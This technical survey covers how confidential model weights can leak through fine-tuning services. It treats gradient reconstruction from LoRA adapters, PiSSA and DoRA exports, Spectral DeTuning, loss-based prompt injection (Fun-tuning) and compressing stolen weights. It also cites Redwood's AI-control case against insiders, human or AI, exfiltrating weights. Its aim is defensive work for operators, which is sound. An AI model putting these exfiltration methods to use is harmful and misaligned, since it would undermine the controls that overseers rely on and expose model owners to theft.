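Tinker trains adapters, so the relevant gradients are those of B and A. Write G for the full gradient, the one that the weight matrix itself would receive. If the entry of B in row i and column k rises by a tiny ε, row i of W' changes by εγ times row k of A. The loss then changes by εγ times the product of G's row i with A's row k. The same reasoning works for A, and the two results are

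gradient of B = γGAᵀ
gradient of A = γBᵀG

Ouyang and colleagues give these formulas, as do He and Fan (2026) in *LoRA-GA²*. Each formula produces a compressed view of G. Tinker's default rank is 32, according to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*. At that rank, for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, GAᵀ has 131,072 entries while G has 16.8 million.

Training usually starts with B = 0. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) shows that this makes the gradient of A zero, leaving only the gradient of B, which is GAᵀ. In the running example, both rows of G are (1, 2). If A is the row (1, 2), then GAᵀ is the column (5, 5). The reader learns the full direction of the errors, (1, 1), but learns only the product of the input (1, 2) with A, which is 5.

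After one training step B is no longer zero and the second view opens. In the example B becomes the column (−0.1, −0.1), the errors fall to (0.5, 0.5), and G has (0.5, 1) in both rows. Now GAᵀ is (2.5, 2.5) and BᵀG is (−0.1, −0.2). Anyone holding the adapter can multiply BᵀG by Aᵀ to get −0.5, and then

(2.5, 2.5) as a column × (−0.1, −0.2) as a row ÷ (−0.5)

has the rows (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1), which is G exactly. The same trick works at any size when the rank of G is no greater than the rank of the adapter and the product BᵀGAᵀ has not lost any of that rank. For a gradient that comes from one token, then, the compression loses nothing.

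It even helps a thief. Full gradients are far bulkier than their content requires, whereas gradients for a rank-1 adapter already have the compact form, 8,192 numbers for each input. So an adapter interface removes the protection that an operator might have expected from the sheer bulk of gradients, while the equations they supply for the secret weights stay the same. (They are equations for W + γBA, but the researcher knows B and A and can subtract.)

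These results are derived mathematically, and apparently nobody has published a recovery of base weights from adapter gradients. A real attempt would have to deal with the rounding, nonlinear steps and nearly useless directions discussed earlier. Published attacks on LoRA gradients have other targets. For example, *MineGrad* (2026) recovers private fine-tuning data in federated learning, using a malicious server that tampers with the model it distributes.

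### Optimizer, batch size and starting point

In a service like Tinker, the server accumulates gradients and an optimizer uses them to update the adapter. The customer can then download the adapter but does not receive the gradients themselves. How much of the gradient information the adapter retains depends on seemingly minor implementation details.

With plain gradient descent, the change in B after one step is −ηγGAᵀ, so a user who downloads the adapter before and after the step can recover B's gradient. Adam's steps reveal less because Adam divides the running average of each entry's gradients by their typical size. The first step therefore reveals little beyond the sign of each entry. Later steps reveal how an entry's gradients compare with one another over time, but not their overall scale, because multiplying them all by the same factor would leave the steps unchanged. How much this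 hinders an attack on the weights is unclear. It also depends on a small constant in Adam's formula that prevents division by zero. In the sample call from Fireworks AI, the user sets this constant, and if it is much larger than the gradients, the steps become proportional to them again. An operator who relies on Adam to limit the leak should therefore set the constant to a fixed value.

Muon, a newer optimizer, gives every direction in an update the same size. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) adapts it to LoRA using only the part of G that the current adapter can express. For a one-token gradient, making the sizes equal removes only the gradient's length, and the previous section showed that lengths are hardly needed.

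Batch size matters more than the optimizer. Once a batch holds many more independent tokens than the adapter's rank, the exact reconstruction fails. Ouyang and colleagues split G into a part that the adapter can express and a remainder that it cannot, which they call the normal gradient. For a 4,096-wide matrix and a rank-32 adapter, the expressible part has about 1.6% of G's dimensions. However, an operator cannot rely on counting tokens, because the researcher chooses the numbers c_t. A batch of ten thousand tokens in which all but one have a c_t of zero, or nearly zero, is in effect a batch of one. Its gradient may still have a rank above one, since each output in a transformer depends on the tokens before it. This is another reason to check the rank of the gradient itself and whether a few directions account for nearly all of it.

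The operator also needs a rule for choosing the starting A. While B = 0, the model behaves exactly like the base model whatever A contains, so the same text gives the same G. If the researcher can restart with a new A each time, 128 restarts at rank 32 reveal G along 4,096 independent directions, which is all of it. *Optimal low-rank stochastic gradient estimation for LLM training* (2026) proves a related result, that gradients compressed through freshly drawn random matrices equal the full gradient on average. If the operator draws A once for each project and keeps it, every restart reveals the same 1/128 of G.

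However, the errors are still visible when A is fixed. In an attention layer, the *output* matrix follows the *value* matrix, with no nonlinear function applied to the vectors between them. The errors at the value matrix are the errors at the output matrix multiplied by the output matrix's transpose, so the errors alone give equations for the output matrix. A also changes once training is under way.

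The most useful restriction may therefore be on how often the researcher can download. He and Fan write the total change after T steps, for small steps, as approximately

−ηγ²(G₁ + G₂ + … + G_T)A₀ᵀA₀

where A₀ is the starting A. *GoRA* (2025) describes LoRA in similar terms, as a device that accumulates and compresses gradients. Somebody who gets only the final adapter of a thousand-step run has one sum of a thousand gradients, seen through A₀. Somebody who downloads the adapter after every step can subtract neighbouring files and take the sum apart.

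As with full gradients, the amount of data a researcher takes out still limits how much of the model can leak. One 8-gigabyte adapter cannot hold a whole 2-terabyte model, though it could hold a few of its matrices.

### The case for output-only interfaces

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organization Redwood Research, made the best-known argument for such interfaces in the organization's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* (October 2025). He was mainly concerned with a company's own staff, human or AI, rather than visitors. His informed guess is that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at leading AI companies do it with scripts on machines that can read the weights. Such a researcher could copy the weights, split them into fragments and smuggle them out one at a time, or run the model where nobody logs what it does. With an interface like Tinker's,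 the same researcher could fine-tune the model without having access to its weights.

Shlegeris thinks that the majority of machine learning research at these companies, perhaps the vast majority, could go on without access to the weights of powerful models. Most work on reinforcement learning and on how training affects a model's personality would fit the interface. Some other work, such as making training run faster, could use small models or early checkpoints. The main exception is research on model internals. He adds that even if one researcher in ten still needed the weights, the company could concentrate its attention on that one. (Thinking Machines gave Redwood early access in exchange for bug reports and permission to mention its name, which he discloses.)

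The derivation above does not undermine this argument, because he is comparing the interface with direct access to the weights, and almost any interface is a large improvement on that. He names two remaining dangers, that a researcher might hack the servers or might secretly train the model to misbehave. The derivation adds a third, that a researcher might read weights out of downloaded adapters, at least when they can choose the optimizer and download after every step. Employees seldom need to download adapters, since they can test the trained model through the same interface, so a company could keep the adapters in-house with little inconvenience. An outside researcher, however, may be there specifically to get the adapter.

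He suggests that the interface could easily support full-weight training. That would be safe if the trained weights stayed on the server, but if researchers could download weight deltas, the weight decay problem would return and the deltas would again be as large as the model. Fireworks AI already offers full-parameter training alongside LoRA, with custom training loops.

### Loss values as a leak

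Even an interface that releases no adapter returns some information. According to Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions*, each gradient call returns the log-probability of every target token and the summed loss. Customers need figures like these to tell whether training is working.

*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed that reported training losses can be a security problem. Google's interface for fine-tuning its closed Gemini models reported the training loss at every step. The researchers ran fine-tuning jobs that barely changed the model, so the reported loss approximated the base model's log-probabilities. Several companies had by then stopped returning log-probabilities in ordinary use, or limited them, because attackers can use them to search for harmful prompts. The researchers used the reported losses to build prompt injections (text planted in a model's input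 that makes it follow an attacker's instructions) that succeeded 65% to 82% of the time on a standard benchmark.

Labunets and colleagues reported the problem in November 2024. In April 2025 Google restricted the learning rate so that customers could no longer make such tiny changes, and set a minimum batch size of 4 so that they could not match losses to individual inputs. The researchers think the conflict between security and usefulness is hard to remove, because honest developers use the same controls and loss figures.

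This leak reveals more about the model's behavior than about its weights. Each loss is a single number, so recovering a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix from 16-bit losses would take at least 16.8 million of them. Log-probabilities for many candidate tokens reveal more, as the 2024 attack on the final matrix of production models showed.

### What providers allow in 2026

No major seller of closed models seems to let customers both write their own loss and download the trained weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a service in which the customer uploads examples, picks one of a few preset training methods and uses the finished model through OpenAI's interface. The method closest to a custom loss trains a reasoning model on grades for its answers. Amazon keeps customers' trained Nova checkpoints in accounts that it controls. The Gemini interface that Labunets and colleagues studied let customers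 set the learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data, but not the loss.

OpenAI is also ending its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI, organizations that had never used fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. The main models that customers could still fine-tune, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, will shut down on 14 January, along with their fine-tuned versions.

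Services commonly let customers write their own loss function only when the model's weights are already public. For example, Together AI's *Together Post-Training* lets customers write their own training loop for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, much as Tinker does. Commercial services have therefore not had to protect a confidential model while letting a safety researcher write her own loss and download the adapter.

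## What an ordinary adapter reveals about its base model

If an honest researcher trains with a standard recipe and exports one adapter at the end of the run, the file reveals the model's exact dimensions but very little about its weights. However, some popular recipes copy part of W into the adapter, and a researcher who exports merged weights releases nearly all of W.

### What the shapes give away

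An adapter file stores a B and an A for each matrix that the researcher trained, and their shapes reveal the matrix's size. The stored names usually show what each matrix does and which layer it belongs to. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) downloaded 15 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion from a public marketplace and inspected the files to find their rank and which matrices they covered.

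An adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B would show 32 layers with seven matrices each. Their sizes account for 6.98 billion of the model's 8.03 billion weights. Most of the rest are in the tables that turn words into vectors and back.

Companies rarely publish the number of layers or the layer widths of their strongest models, so outsiders have to estimate them. A single adapter trained on all layers would reveal exactly how many layers the model has. An operator can replace the names in the adapter file with codes, and can limit training to a few layers so that the file reveals only a minimum number, but the widths stay visible either way.

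### What training writes into the numbers

Since the usual starting values of B and A do not come from W, information about the model can enter an ordinary adapter only through the gradients. In the running example, W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the input is (1, 2) and the errors are (1, 1). A starts at (1, 0), B starts at (0, 0) and the step size is 0.1. After two steps, B is (−0.19, −0.19), a multiple of the errors, and A is (1.018, 0.036). A has changed by (0.018, 0.036), a multiple of the input.

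In a real model this happens with many inputs at once. The columns of B become mixtures of error vectors, and the rows of A drift towards mixtures of activations. Both depend on the secret weights of other layers, so the adapter carries some information about those weights. But a rank-16 adapter holds at most 16 mixtures of each kind per matrix, each summed over the whole training run, whereas solving for a 4,096-wide matrix took 4,096 separate activations. The Adam optimizer distorts the mixtures further.

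An adapter retains enough information about its base model to identify it. In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) trained 168 adapters on seven image models with the same architecture but separate pretraining. They measured how closely the directions of pairs of adapters matched, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Adapters trained separately on the same base and task scored 0.42 on average, while adapters for the same task on different bases scored about 0.0002.

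Kawamoto and colleagues explain this by a symmetry of attention. Shuffling an attention head's internal coordinates, or flipping their signs, doesn't change the model's output, so each model ends up with its own arbitrary arrangement, which its adapters have to match. By comparing each adapter with reference adapters of known origin, they identified the correct base model for all 168, even when the references came from other tasks. Cruder features, such as the sizes of the singular values, worked only when the tasks matched. When the tasks differed, accuracy fell to about 25%, compared with 14% for guessing.

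Someone who collects a company's exports could probably use this method to tell which of its products share a base model. That information is commercially interesting but reveals much less than a copy of W would. The method also needs references, and the evidence comes from small image models.

### Why one small adapter cannot determine W

In the running example, the matrix whose rows are (4, 0) and (5, 0) turns the input (1, 2) into (4, 5), just as W does. Training from either matrix therefore produces the same errors, the same steps and exactly the same final adapter, so nobody could tell from the adapter which matrix was the base.

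With more varied training data, fewer matrices would be consistent with the adapter, which would still be too small to identify W. At rank 16, it has 1/128 as many numbers as a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, so even if every bit of it described W, 127/128 of W would remain unknown.

An ordinary adapter falls far short of that limit. Much of A is still its random initialization, and much of the rest reflects the researcher's task. But an operator who approves several hundred adapters for one base over the years has released more numbers than the base contains. Nobody appears to have recovered a base model from a collection of ordinary adapters, though the number of values released doesn't by itself rule it out.

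### PiSSA: an adapter that starts as a copy

LoRA trains slowly at first because B starts at zero. Meng, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *PiSSA*, proposed to start the adapter from W itself. They take the SVD of W, written USVᵀ with the sizes in S and the directions in U and V, and put the r largest pieces into the adapter:

B₀ = U_r √S_r, A₀ = √S_r V_rᵀ

The rest, W − B₀A₀, stays frozen, and training changes only B and A. In the running example, the larger singular piece of W has 1.5 in every entry. A rank-1 PiSSA adapter therefore starts with B₀ = (1.22, 1.22) and A₀ = (1.22, 1.22), whose product is that piece.

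A researcher with no intention of leaking weights has good reason to use PiSSA. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2-7B trained on mathematics problems solved 53% of a standard test with PiSSA and 42% with ordinary LoRA. The PiSSA adapter started as an exact copy of the strongest pieces of W and contained 320 million numbers, 4.7% as many as the whole model.

Training then alters the copy, though probably not by much. Meng and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for one pass through 100,000 examples, or about 780 steps. Adam changes each entry by roughly the learning rate at each step, and the rate fell towards zero during the run, so few entries can have moved by much more than 0.008. By comparison, a component with singular value 10 in a 4,096-wide matrix gives starting entries of about 0.05.

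The format that Meng and colleagues recommend for sharing restores the exact copy. A user who receives only the trained B' and A' would have to repeat the decomposition of W to apply them. Meng and colleagues avoid this by converting the result into an ordinary LoRA adapter of twice the rank. The change to the weights is B'A' − B₀A₀, so one matrix holds B' and B₀ side by side, and the other holds A' stacked on −A₀. Half of the file is then the untouched starting copy, which can be read without any calculation.

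An operator could multiply out the difference and factor it again so that B₀ and A₀ no longer appear as separate blocks, but this gives limited protection. The columns of the difference still span a space that contains the columns of B₀, and its rows span one that contains the rows of A₀. At rank 16, someone who knows these spaces has at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers left to find, instead of 131,072. It is safer to refuse any starting adapter computed from the secret weights. This rule is easy to enforce because only software inside the enclave can compute such an adapter.

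The rule also has to cover methods related to PiSSA. LoftQ, which Meng and colleagues compare with PiSSA, starts the adapter from the largest pieces of the error from rounding W to 4 bits. They also tried starting the adapter from the middle or smallest singular pieces of W, but those adapters trained less well. A researcher who could choose the pieces freely could recover a whole matrix of 4,096 pieces from 32 starting adapters of rank 128.

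### DoRA: storing the lengths

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, split a weight matrix into the lengths of its columns and their directions, and train both. The formula is

W' = m · (W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖

where ‖·‖ takes the length of each column, and m is a row of numbers that multiplies the columns one by one. B and A start as in ordinary LoRA, but m starts as the column lengths of W. In the running example the columns of W are (2, 1) and (1, 2), both of length √5, so m starts as (2.24, 2.24). Liu and colleagues report that DoRA beat LoRA on commonsense questions by 3.7 points on LLaMA-7B and 4.4 points on Llama 3-8B.

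This leak is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, m adds 4,096 numbers to the export, one for every 4,096 weights. *CrossVLA* (2026), which uses one length per output instead of one per column, reports 34.08 million trainable parameters for DoRA and 33.55 million for LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model at rank 32. A length gives a column's size but not its direction. It could still help someone who already has most of the answer. The toy recovery from clipped gradients found W up to one unknown factor, which a single column length would supply.

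Training moves m away from the original lengths, and the file keeps no separate copy of them. An operator can remove most of the leak by exporting the ratio of the trained m to the original lengths. Anyone who applies the adapter inside the enclave can compute those lengths from W.

Exporting a DoRA result as a weight delta leaks far more. Suppose training leaves BA at zero and raises both entries of m by 1%. The new matrix is 1.01 W, so the delta is 0.01 W, a scaled copy of the entire matrix. In general, each column of the delta contains a small multiple of the same column of W, as it does with weight decay. Rounding may hide this when the changes are small, but an operator shouldn't count on it.

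New recipes keep combining these ideas. *Dual Decomposition of Weights and Singular Value Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) uses DoRA's length vector together with PiSSA's start, so its adapter begins with both kinds of information. An operator therefore has to know how a recipe initializes its adapter, because the name "adapter" guarantees nothing. For one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, the exports compare as follows:

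| Export | Numbers | Part of W before training | Part of W after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 131,072 | None | Traces in mixtures of activations and errors |
| PiSSA, trained B' and A' | 131,072 | 16 largest pieces | The same pieces, slightly blurred |
| PiSSA, converted to LoRA | 262,144 | 16 largest pieces | 16 largest pieces, exact |
| DoRA | 135,168 | 4,096 column lengths | The same lengths, slightly changed |
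| Merged matrix | 16,777,216 | All of W | All of W plus a small change |

### Separate adapters and merged weights

The model behaves identically whether the researcher keeps the adapter separate or merges it into W. Merging is a common last step because it makes the model slightly faster to run, so a researcher may ask for merged weights without meaning any harm.

Unlike a separate adapter, a merged file is itself a working copy of the secret model. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) finds that the learned change is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the original weights. An operator who wants to protect the base should therefore never release a complete merged model. The risk is less clear-cut when an operator releases a single merged layer, believing that the adapter disguises it, or when a company publishes several fine-tuned models but keeps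 their common base private. In both cases, somebody who collects a few merged versions can remove the learned changes that disguise the base weights.

### Spectral DeTuning

Developers often fine-tune a base model to refuse dangerous requests and release only the safer version. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen developed Spectral DeTuning, a method that recovers the base model's original weights from several merged models fine-tuned from it. The method doesn't use the separate adapters or any training data, and it never runs the models.

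Write the merged matrices as W'₁ = W + M₁, W'₂ = W + M₂ and so on, where each M has rank at most r. The method looks for one shared matrix W* and one low-rank change per model that together fit all the merged matrices as closely as possible:

1. Take the average of all the merged matrices as the first estimate W*.
2. Subtract W* from each merged matrix and compute the SVD of the difference. Keep only the r largest pieces, which become the estimate of that model's change.
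3. Subtract each estimated change from its merged matrix, and average the results to get a new W*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

The method treats every layer separately, so it works on a single released layer or a whole model. To help it converge, Horwitz and colleagues start by allowing changes of rank one and raise the rank whenever progress stalls. On Stable Diffusion, more than 95% of layers reached high precision with this schedule, compared with fewer than 40% without it.

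An attacker doesn't need to know the ranks beforehand. Subtracting one merged matrix from another cancels W and leaves M₁ − M₂, whose rank is at most the sum of their ranks. Comparing all pairs gave the correct ranks in hundreds of test combinations. The same subtraction identifies a model with a different base, because W doesn't cancel and the difference has full rank.

One or two models are not enough to recover W. Suppose W has three rows, and fine-tuning changed only the top row in model X, only the middle row in model Y and only the bottom row in model Z. The top row is the same in Y and Z, so it must be the original. With only X and Y, the top rows differ and we can't tell which is the original. Real adapters change mixtures of rows, but the same argument applies. In exact arithmetic, three merged models determine W if their changes don't overlap and three times the rank is no more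 than the width of the matrix.

In practice the method needed more models than that. Horwitz and colleagues report errors on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts to a typical error per weight.

| Base model | Merged models used | Rank | Error of a fine-tuned model | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ViT) | 5 | 16 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 32 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
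| Mistral-7B, trained on example answers | 12 | 64 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, trained on preferences | 8 | 64 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The preference-trained Mistral models were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to make a model follow human wishes by training it on pairs of better and worse answers. The Stable Diffusion result is the most realistic of the four because it used adapters from a public marketplace, trained by strangers. The recovered model produced almost the same images as the original, scoring 0.009 on a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical. A fine-tuned model scored 0.514. A cluster of old desktop graphics cards could recover Mistral's weights in under five minutes.

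In two tests on the image classifier, precision held up well at ranks 8 and 12 but fell sharply at rank 32. On Stable Diffusion, six models with ranks from 8 to 100 gave a somewhat worse result than the set with uniform rank. Three models should contain enough information at these ranks, so the failures probably come from the algorithm, and a better one might succeed with fewer models. Horwitz and colleagues also expect such improvements. Releasing only four merged models is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

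Rounding merged weights to 16 bits is also a poor safeguard. Preference training typically changed each weight in the Mistral models by about 0.00001, roughly a tenth of the gap between neighbouring 16-bit values near 0.02. If the base is also stored in 16 bits, adding such a change to a weight of 0.02 and rounding usually gives back the original weight. Even one merged file would therefore contain many of the base's larger weights exactly.

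### Limits, follow-ups and defences

Spectral DeTuning doesn't work on separate adapters. It removes M from merged weights to recover W, but someone who has only the adapters already knows every M and has no merged weights to remove it from. If even one merged version is released, a recipient who has the matching adapter can subtract it to recover W. An operator therefore has to check a request for merged weights against all previously released adapters.

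The method also assumes that each change has low rank. Full fine-tuning breaks this assumption, and so does merging a DoRA adapter, because rescaling the columns changes the matrix in every direction. Horwitz and colleagues leave other kinds of fine-tuning to future work. These limits give an operator little protection, since any merged model closely approximates the base even if nobody can recover the exact weights.

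Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence in 2024, and there still seems to be none aimed at this attack. Recent work on protecting released weights mostly tries to stop people from combining a published model with others to take over its skills without permission, which is also called merging. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) alters the weights so that the protected model still works but merging it reduces accuracy by up to 90%, though this does not hide the base model's weights.

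Other defences multiply the released weights by a secret matrix P, for example one that shuffles the neurons. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* describes how to undo this when the base is public. The learned change is so small that the protected matrix is almost exactly WP, so an attacker who knows W can solve for a matrix that reverses P. If the base is confidential, the attacker has no public W to compare with. But if the operator shuffled each merged export differently, an attacker might be able to use one export as the reference for the others, because all of them were close to W before shuffling. If the operator used the same shuffle every time, Spectral DeTuning would recover the shuffled base, which works just as well as the original.

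Other researchers use the close relation between a model and its fine-tuned versions to settle ownership questions. *Origin Tracer* (2025) tests whether a given model is a LoRA fine-tune of a particular base. The test needs a candidate base, so it cannot reveal an unknown one.

### What an adapter reveals about its own training

An adapter contains much more information about how it was made than about its base model. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Ten came from ordinary training on good answers. Eight came from DPO with the preferences reversed, which taught the model to favour harmful answers, and six came from DPO that rewarded unhelpful ones. Paul computed another ten without training, from directions in the model's activations that he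 associated with refusing requests or with flattery.

For each adapter, he computed the SVD of BA in every layer and recorded the size of the components, how evenly that size was spread among them, and how closely their directions matched those of the ordinary adapters. A simple classifier then separated every pair of categories perfectly in the test set, including the two kinds of reversed preferences, which differed only in their training data. Direction had about 10 times as much influence on the classifier as spread and 30 times as much as size. Size mainly reflected how long training had lasted.

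Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score also had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the share of harmful requests that the model obeyed. Models with adapters trained towards harmful answers complied with 27% of such requests on average, compared with 11% for models with ordinary adapters.

These results are weaker than the perfect scores suggest. The test sets held two to five adapters per category. The ordinary and reversed adapters also came from different training methods, so the classifier may have learned to recognize DPO instead of bad intentions, though this doesn't affect the comparison between the two DPO groups. Those groups used the same random seed and small datasets, and the adapters within each group differed mostly in the number of training steps, so the test adapters were probably close relatives of the training ones.

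The classifier also failed on a new method. Paul trained it to tell ordinary adapters from DPO ones, then tested it on the computed adapters, and it rated every one of them healthier than every DPO adapter. The computed adapters made the model produce gibberish, so they are a poor stand-in for a working alternative method. Still, anyone who inspects exports with such a classifier can trust it only for the training methods in its training data.

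An adapter also reveals information about its training data. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for one small language model on 18 public datasets. A classifier using statistics from the adapter weights identified the dataset every time, including for an additional adapter per dataset trained on a fresh sample of its text. For datasets the classifier had never seen, it guessed the subject area correctly only 42% of the time. Chance would give 20%, and the uncertainty is large enough that the difference could be luck. For text-to-image models, *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) estimates how many images an adapter was trained on. A researcher who works with sensitive data, such as examples of dangerous requests, may therefore have more reason than the model's owner to be careful about who receives an ordinary adapter.

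## How much of a model's ability survives in an incomplete copy

Most of the leaks described so far would be partial. A PiSSA adapter reveals the largest singular components of each matrix, a merged file may cover only one layer, and a cap on exports may stop a thief long before the copy is complete. A partial leak does serious harm only if somebody can turn it into a working model. How hard that is depends on whether the copy keeps only some directions of each matrix, stores every weight too coarsely, or lacks whole layers.

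### The best low-rank copy

The *energy* of a matrix is the sum of the squares of its entries, which equals the sum of the squares of its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … The Eckart–Young theorem of 1936 identifies the best copy of a given rank. Among all matrices of rank r, the closest to W is W_r, the sum of W's r largest singular pieces. The error is the energy of the remaining pieces:

‖W − W_r‖² = σ_{r+1}² + σ_{r+2}² + …

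Recent work on compression, such as *SigmaScale* (2026), calls this the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem because of an extension published in 1960.

In the running example, W has singular values 3 and 1, so its energy is 3² + 1² = 10. The best rank-one copy, with 1.5 in every entry, omits only the component with singular value 1, so it keeps 90% of the energy, the most any rank-one matrix can keep.

A low-rank copy takes as much storage as an adapter of the same rank, so halving the file size of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix means reducing it to rank 1,024, which discards three quarters of its singular directions. The copy stays close to the original only if the singular values fall quickly.

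### How fast the singular values fall

A weight matrix starts out random, and the Marchenko–Pastur law describes the singular values of a large random matrix. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared this law with the singular values of weight matrices from three open language models, BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B. Training had pushed some singular values well outside the random range, especially in the attention layers' query matrices, but the output matrices in those layers had stayed close to random.

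*VeFA* (2025) reports that in three smaller models, including GPT-2 Medium, the top two thirds of the directions hold more than 99% of the energy. That is only slightly more than in a square matrix of pure noise, where the Marchenko–Pastur law gives about 97%. *SMoA* (2026) accordingly describes trained matrices as long-tailed and close to full rank.

*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for moving adapters between models, makes the much stronger claim that the first 320 singular values of a 3,072-wide matrix hold over 99% of its energy. If that were true, a thief could store nearly all of a matrix's energy in about a fifth of its size. But Xia and colleagues calculated this figure by assuming that each squared singular value is 3% to 8% smaller than the one before it. They did not measure it. Even at 3%, half of the energy would lie in the first 23 directions.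 They support the assumption partly with an earlier finding that adjusting only 200 numbers can achieve about 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. That finding concerns how small a useful change to a model can be, so it is not evidence about the singular values of W.

The published spectra contradict the claim that the first 320 directions hold about 99% of the energy. If 99% of the energy takes two thirds of the directions, a 3,072-wide matrix would need about 2,000 directions to hold that much. A steady decay fitted to that point puts about half of the energy in the first 320, compared with about a third for pure noise. The models in *VeFA* are at most 1,024 wide, so the share may differ in a wider model, but it is unlikely to be near 99%.

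### What accuracy remains

Practical methods do better than plain truncation. *AA-SVD* (2026) notes that plain truncation has repeatedly failed to preserve accuracy in large networks. SVD-LLM, a widely used method, weights the matrix by the activations it normally receives, so that it minimizes error in the layer's output rather than in the weights. The method in *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues, 2026) also weights each direction by its effect on the loss, and adds a search that gives each layer its own rank.

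The table shows their average scores for Llama 3-8B on six multiple-choice tests. The intact model scored 63.3, and guessing would score about 33.

| Share of numbers kept | Rank of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | SVD-LLM | Thoma and colleagues, equal shares | Thoma and colleagues, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,843 | 52.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| 80% | 1,638 | – | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| 70% | 1,434 | 37.7 | 43.7 | 49.9 |
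| 60% | 1,229 | – | 36.2 | 44.2 |

With 60% of the numbers, the best copy keeps about a third of the model's margin over guessing. Copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B did about as badly at that size, scoring 43.8 and 45.6. The largest commonly used adapters have a rank of 128, which is 3% of the directions of a 4,096-wide matrix. The singular pieces in a PiSSA adapter therefore do leak secret numbers, but they would make a useless model on their own.

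*Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) reached a similar result by a different method. SVD-LLM could compress an ordinarily trained 500-million-parameter model by a factor of only 1.14 before its loss rose by 4%. Penalizing high rank throughout training raised that factor to 1.89. Applying the penalty afterwards, in a short fine-tuning run, reduced quality much more for the same reduction in rank. So a thief who steals ordinary weights cannot easily make them low-rank. The optimizer also matters, because models trained with Muon ended up with higher ranks than those trained with Adam.

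### Why retained energy is not retained ability

The rank-one copy in the running example keeps 90% of the energy, but for the input (1, −1), W gives (1, −1) and the copy gives (0, 0). Energy measures how large the weights are in each direction, not how often the model uses that direction. If most inputs look like (1, −1), the copy is missing the direction the model uses most.

Real models show the same effect. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) truncated the weight changes from training in small transformers that had learned simple algorithms. The models still performed at chance when the truncated changes kept about 88% of their energy, and they began to recover only when the rank was nearly twice as high. Staats and colleagues deleted Pythia's singular values a tenth at a time and found that, in the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing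 a tenth from the middle.

Small singular values seem to matter most after fine-tuning. Deleting the smallest tenth from BERT before fine-tuning it on yes/no questions left its accuracy almost unchanged, but deleting them afterwards made accuracy fall sharply. Staats and colleagues think this explains why *The Truth is in There* (2023), which did not fine-tune its models first, could cut the rank of attention matrices without harm. Commercial models are all fine-tuned, so a low-rank copy of one may lose the behaviour it learned in fine-tuning before its general knowledge of language.

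The damage is hard to predict from the spectrum. When Thoma and colleagues let a solver distribute ranks among the layers by energy alone, Llama 3-8B's perplexity was 66, compared with 34 when every layer got the same share. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) reports a formula whose predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual loss of accuracy, but only for attention layers and one compression method. It was the best of about 60 formulas tried on small sets of cases. For plain truncation, the best correlation across all layers was 0.28.

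### Compressing every weight

A thief can instead keep every direction and store each weight with fewer bits. Xu estimates that a 16-bit weight holds only 10 to 12 bits of information, since most weights use a narrow range of exponents, so even an exact copy needs about a quarter to a third less space than its nominal size.

Companies already go further and run models at about 4 bits per weight, using formats that a chip can compute with quickly. A thief only needs a compressed file small enough to get out, even if it can't run in that form, because the thief can then expand it to full size and repair it by further training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how much more a model can be compressed when the file doesn't have to run.

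Brown and colleagues' method divides each matrix into short groups of weights and replaces each group with the nearest entry in a shared list, or codebook. For example, with groups of eight weights and a codebook of 256 entries, the file stores one 8-bit index per group, or one bit per weight. The method then repeats this procedure on the remaining error, up to four times, and adds a scaling factor for each group. After expanding the file, they trained the model on ordinary text and then on example conversations, all from public datasets.

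They tested the resulting models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25. The last column gives the loss on web text, where lower is better.

| Model and retraining | Bits per weight | MMLU | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, 1 billion tokens | 16 (original, not retrained) | 56.5 | 3.28 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 3.33 |
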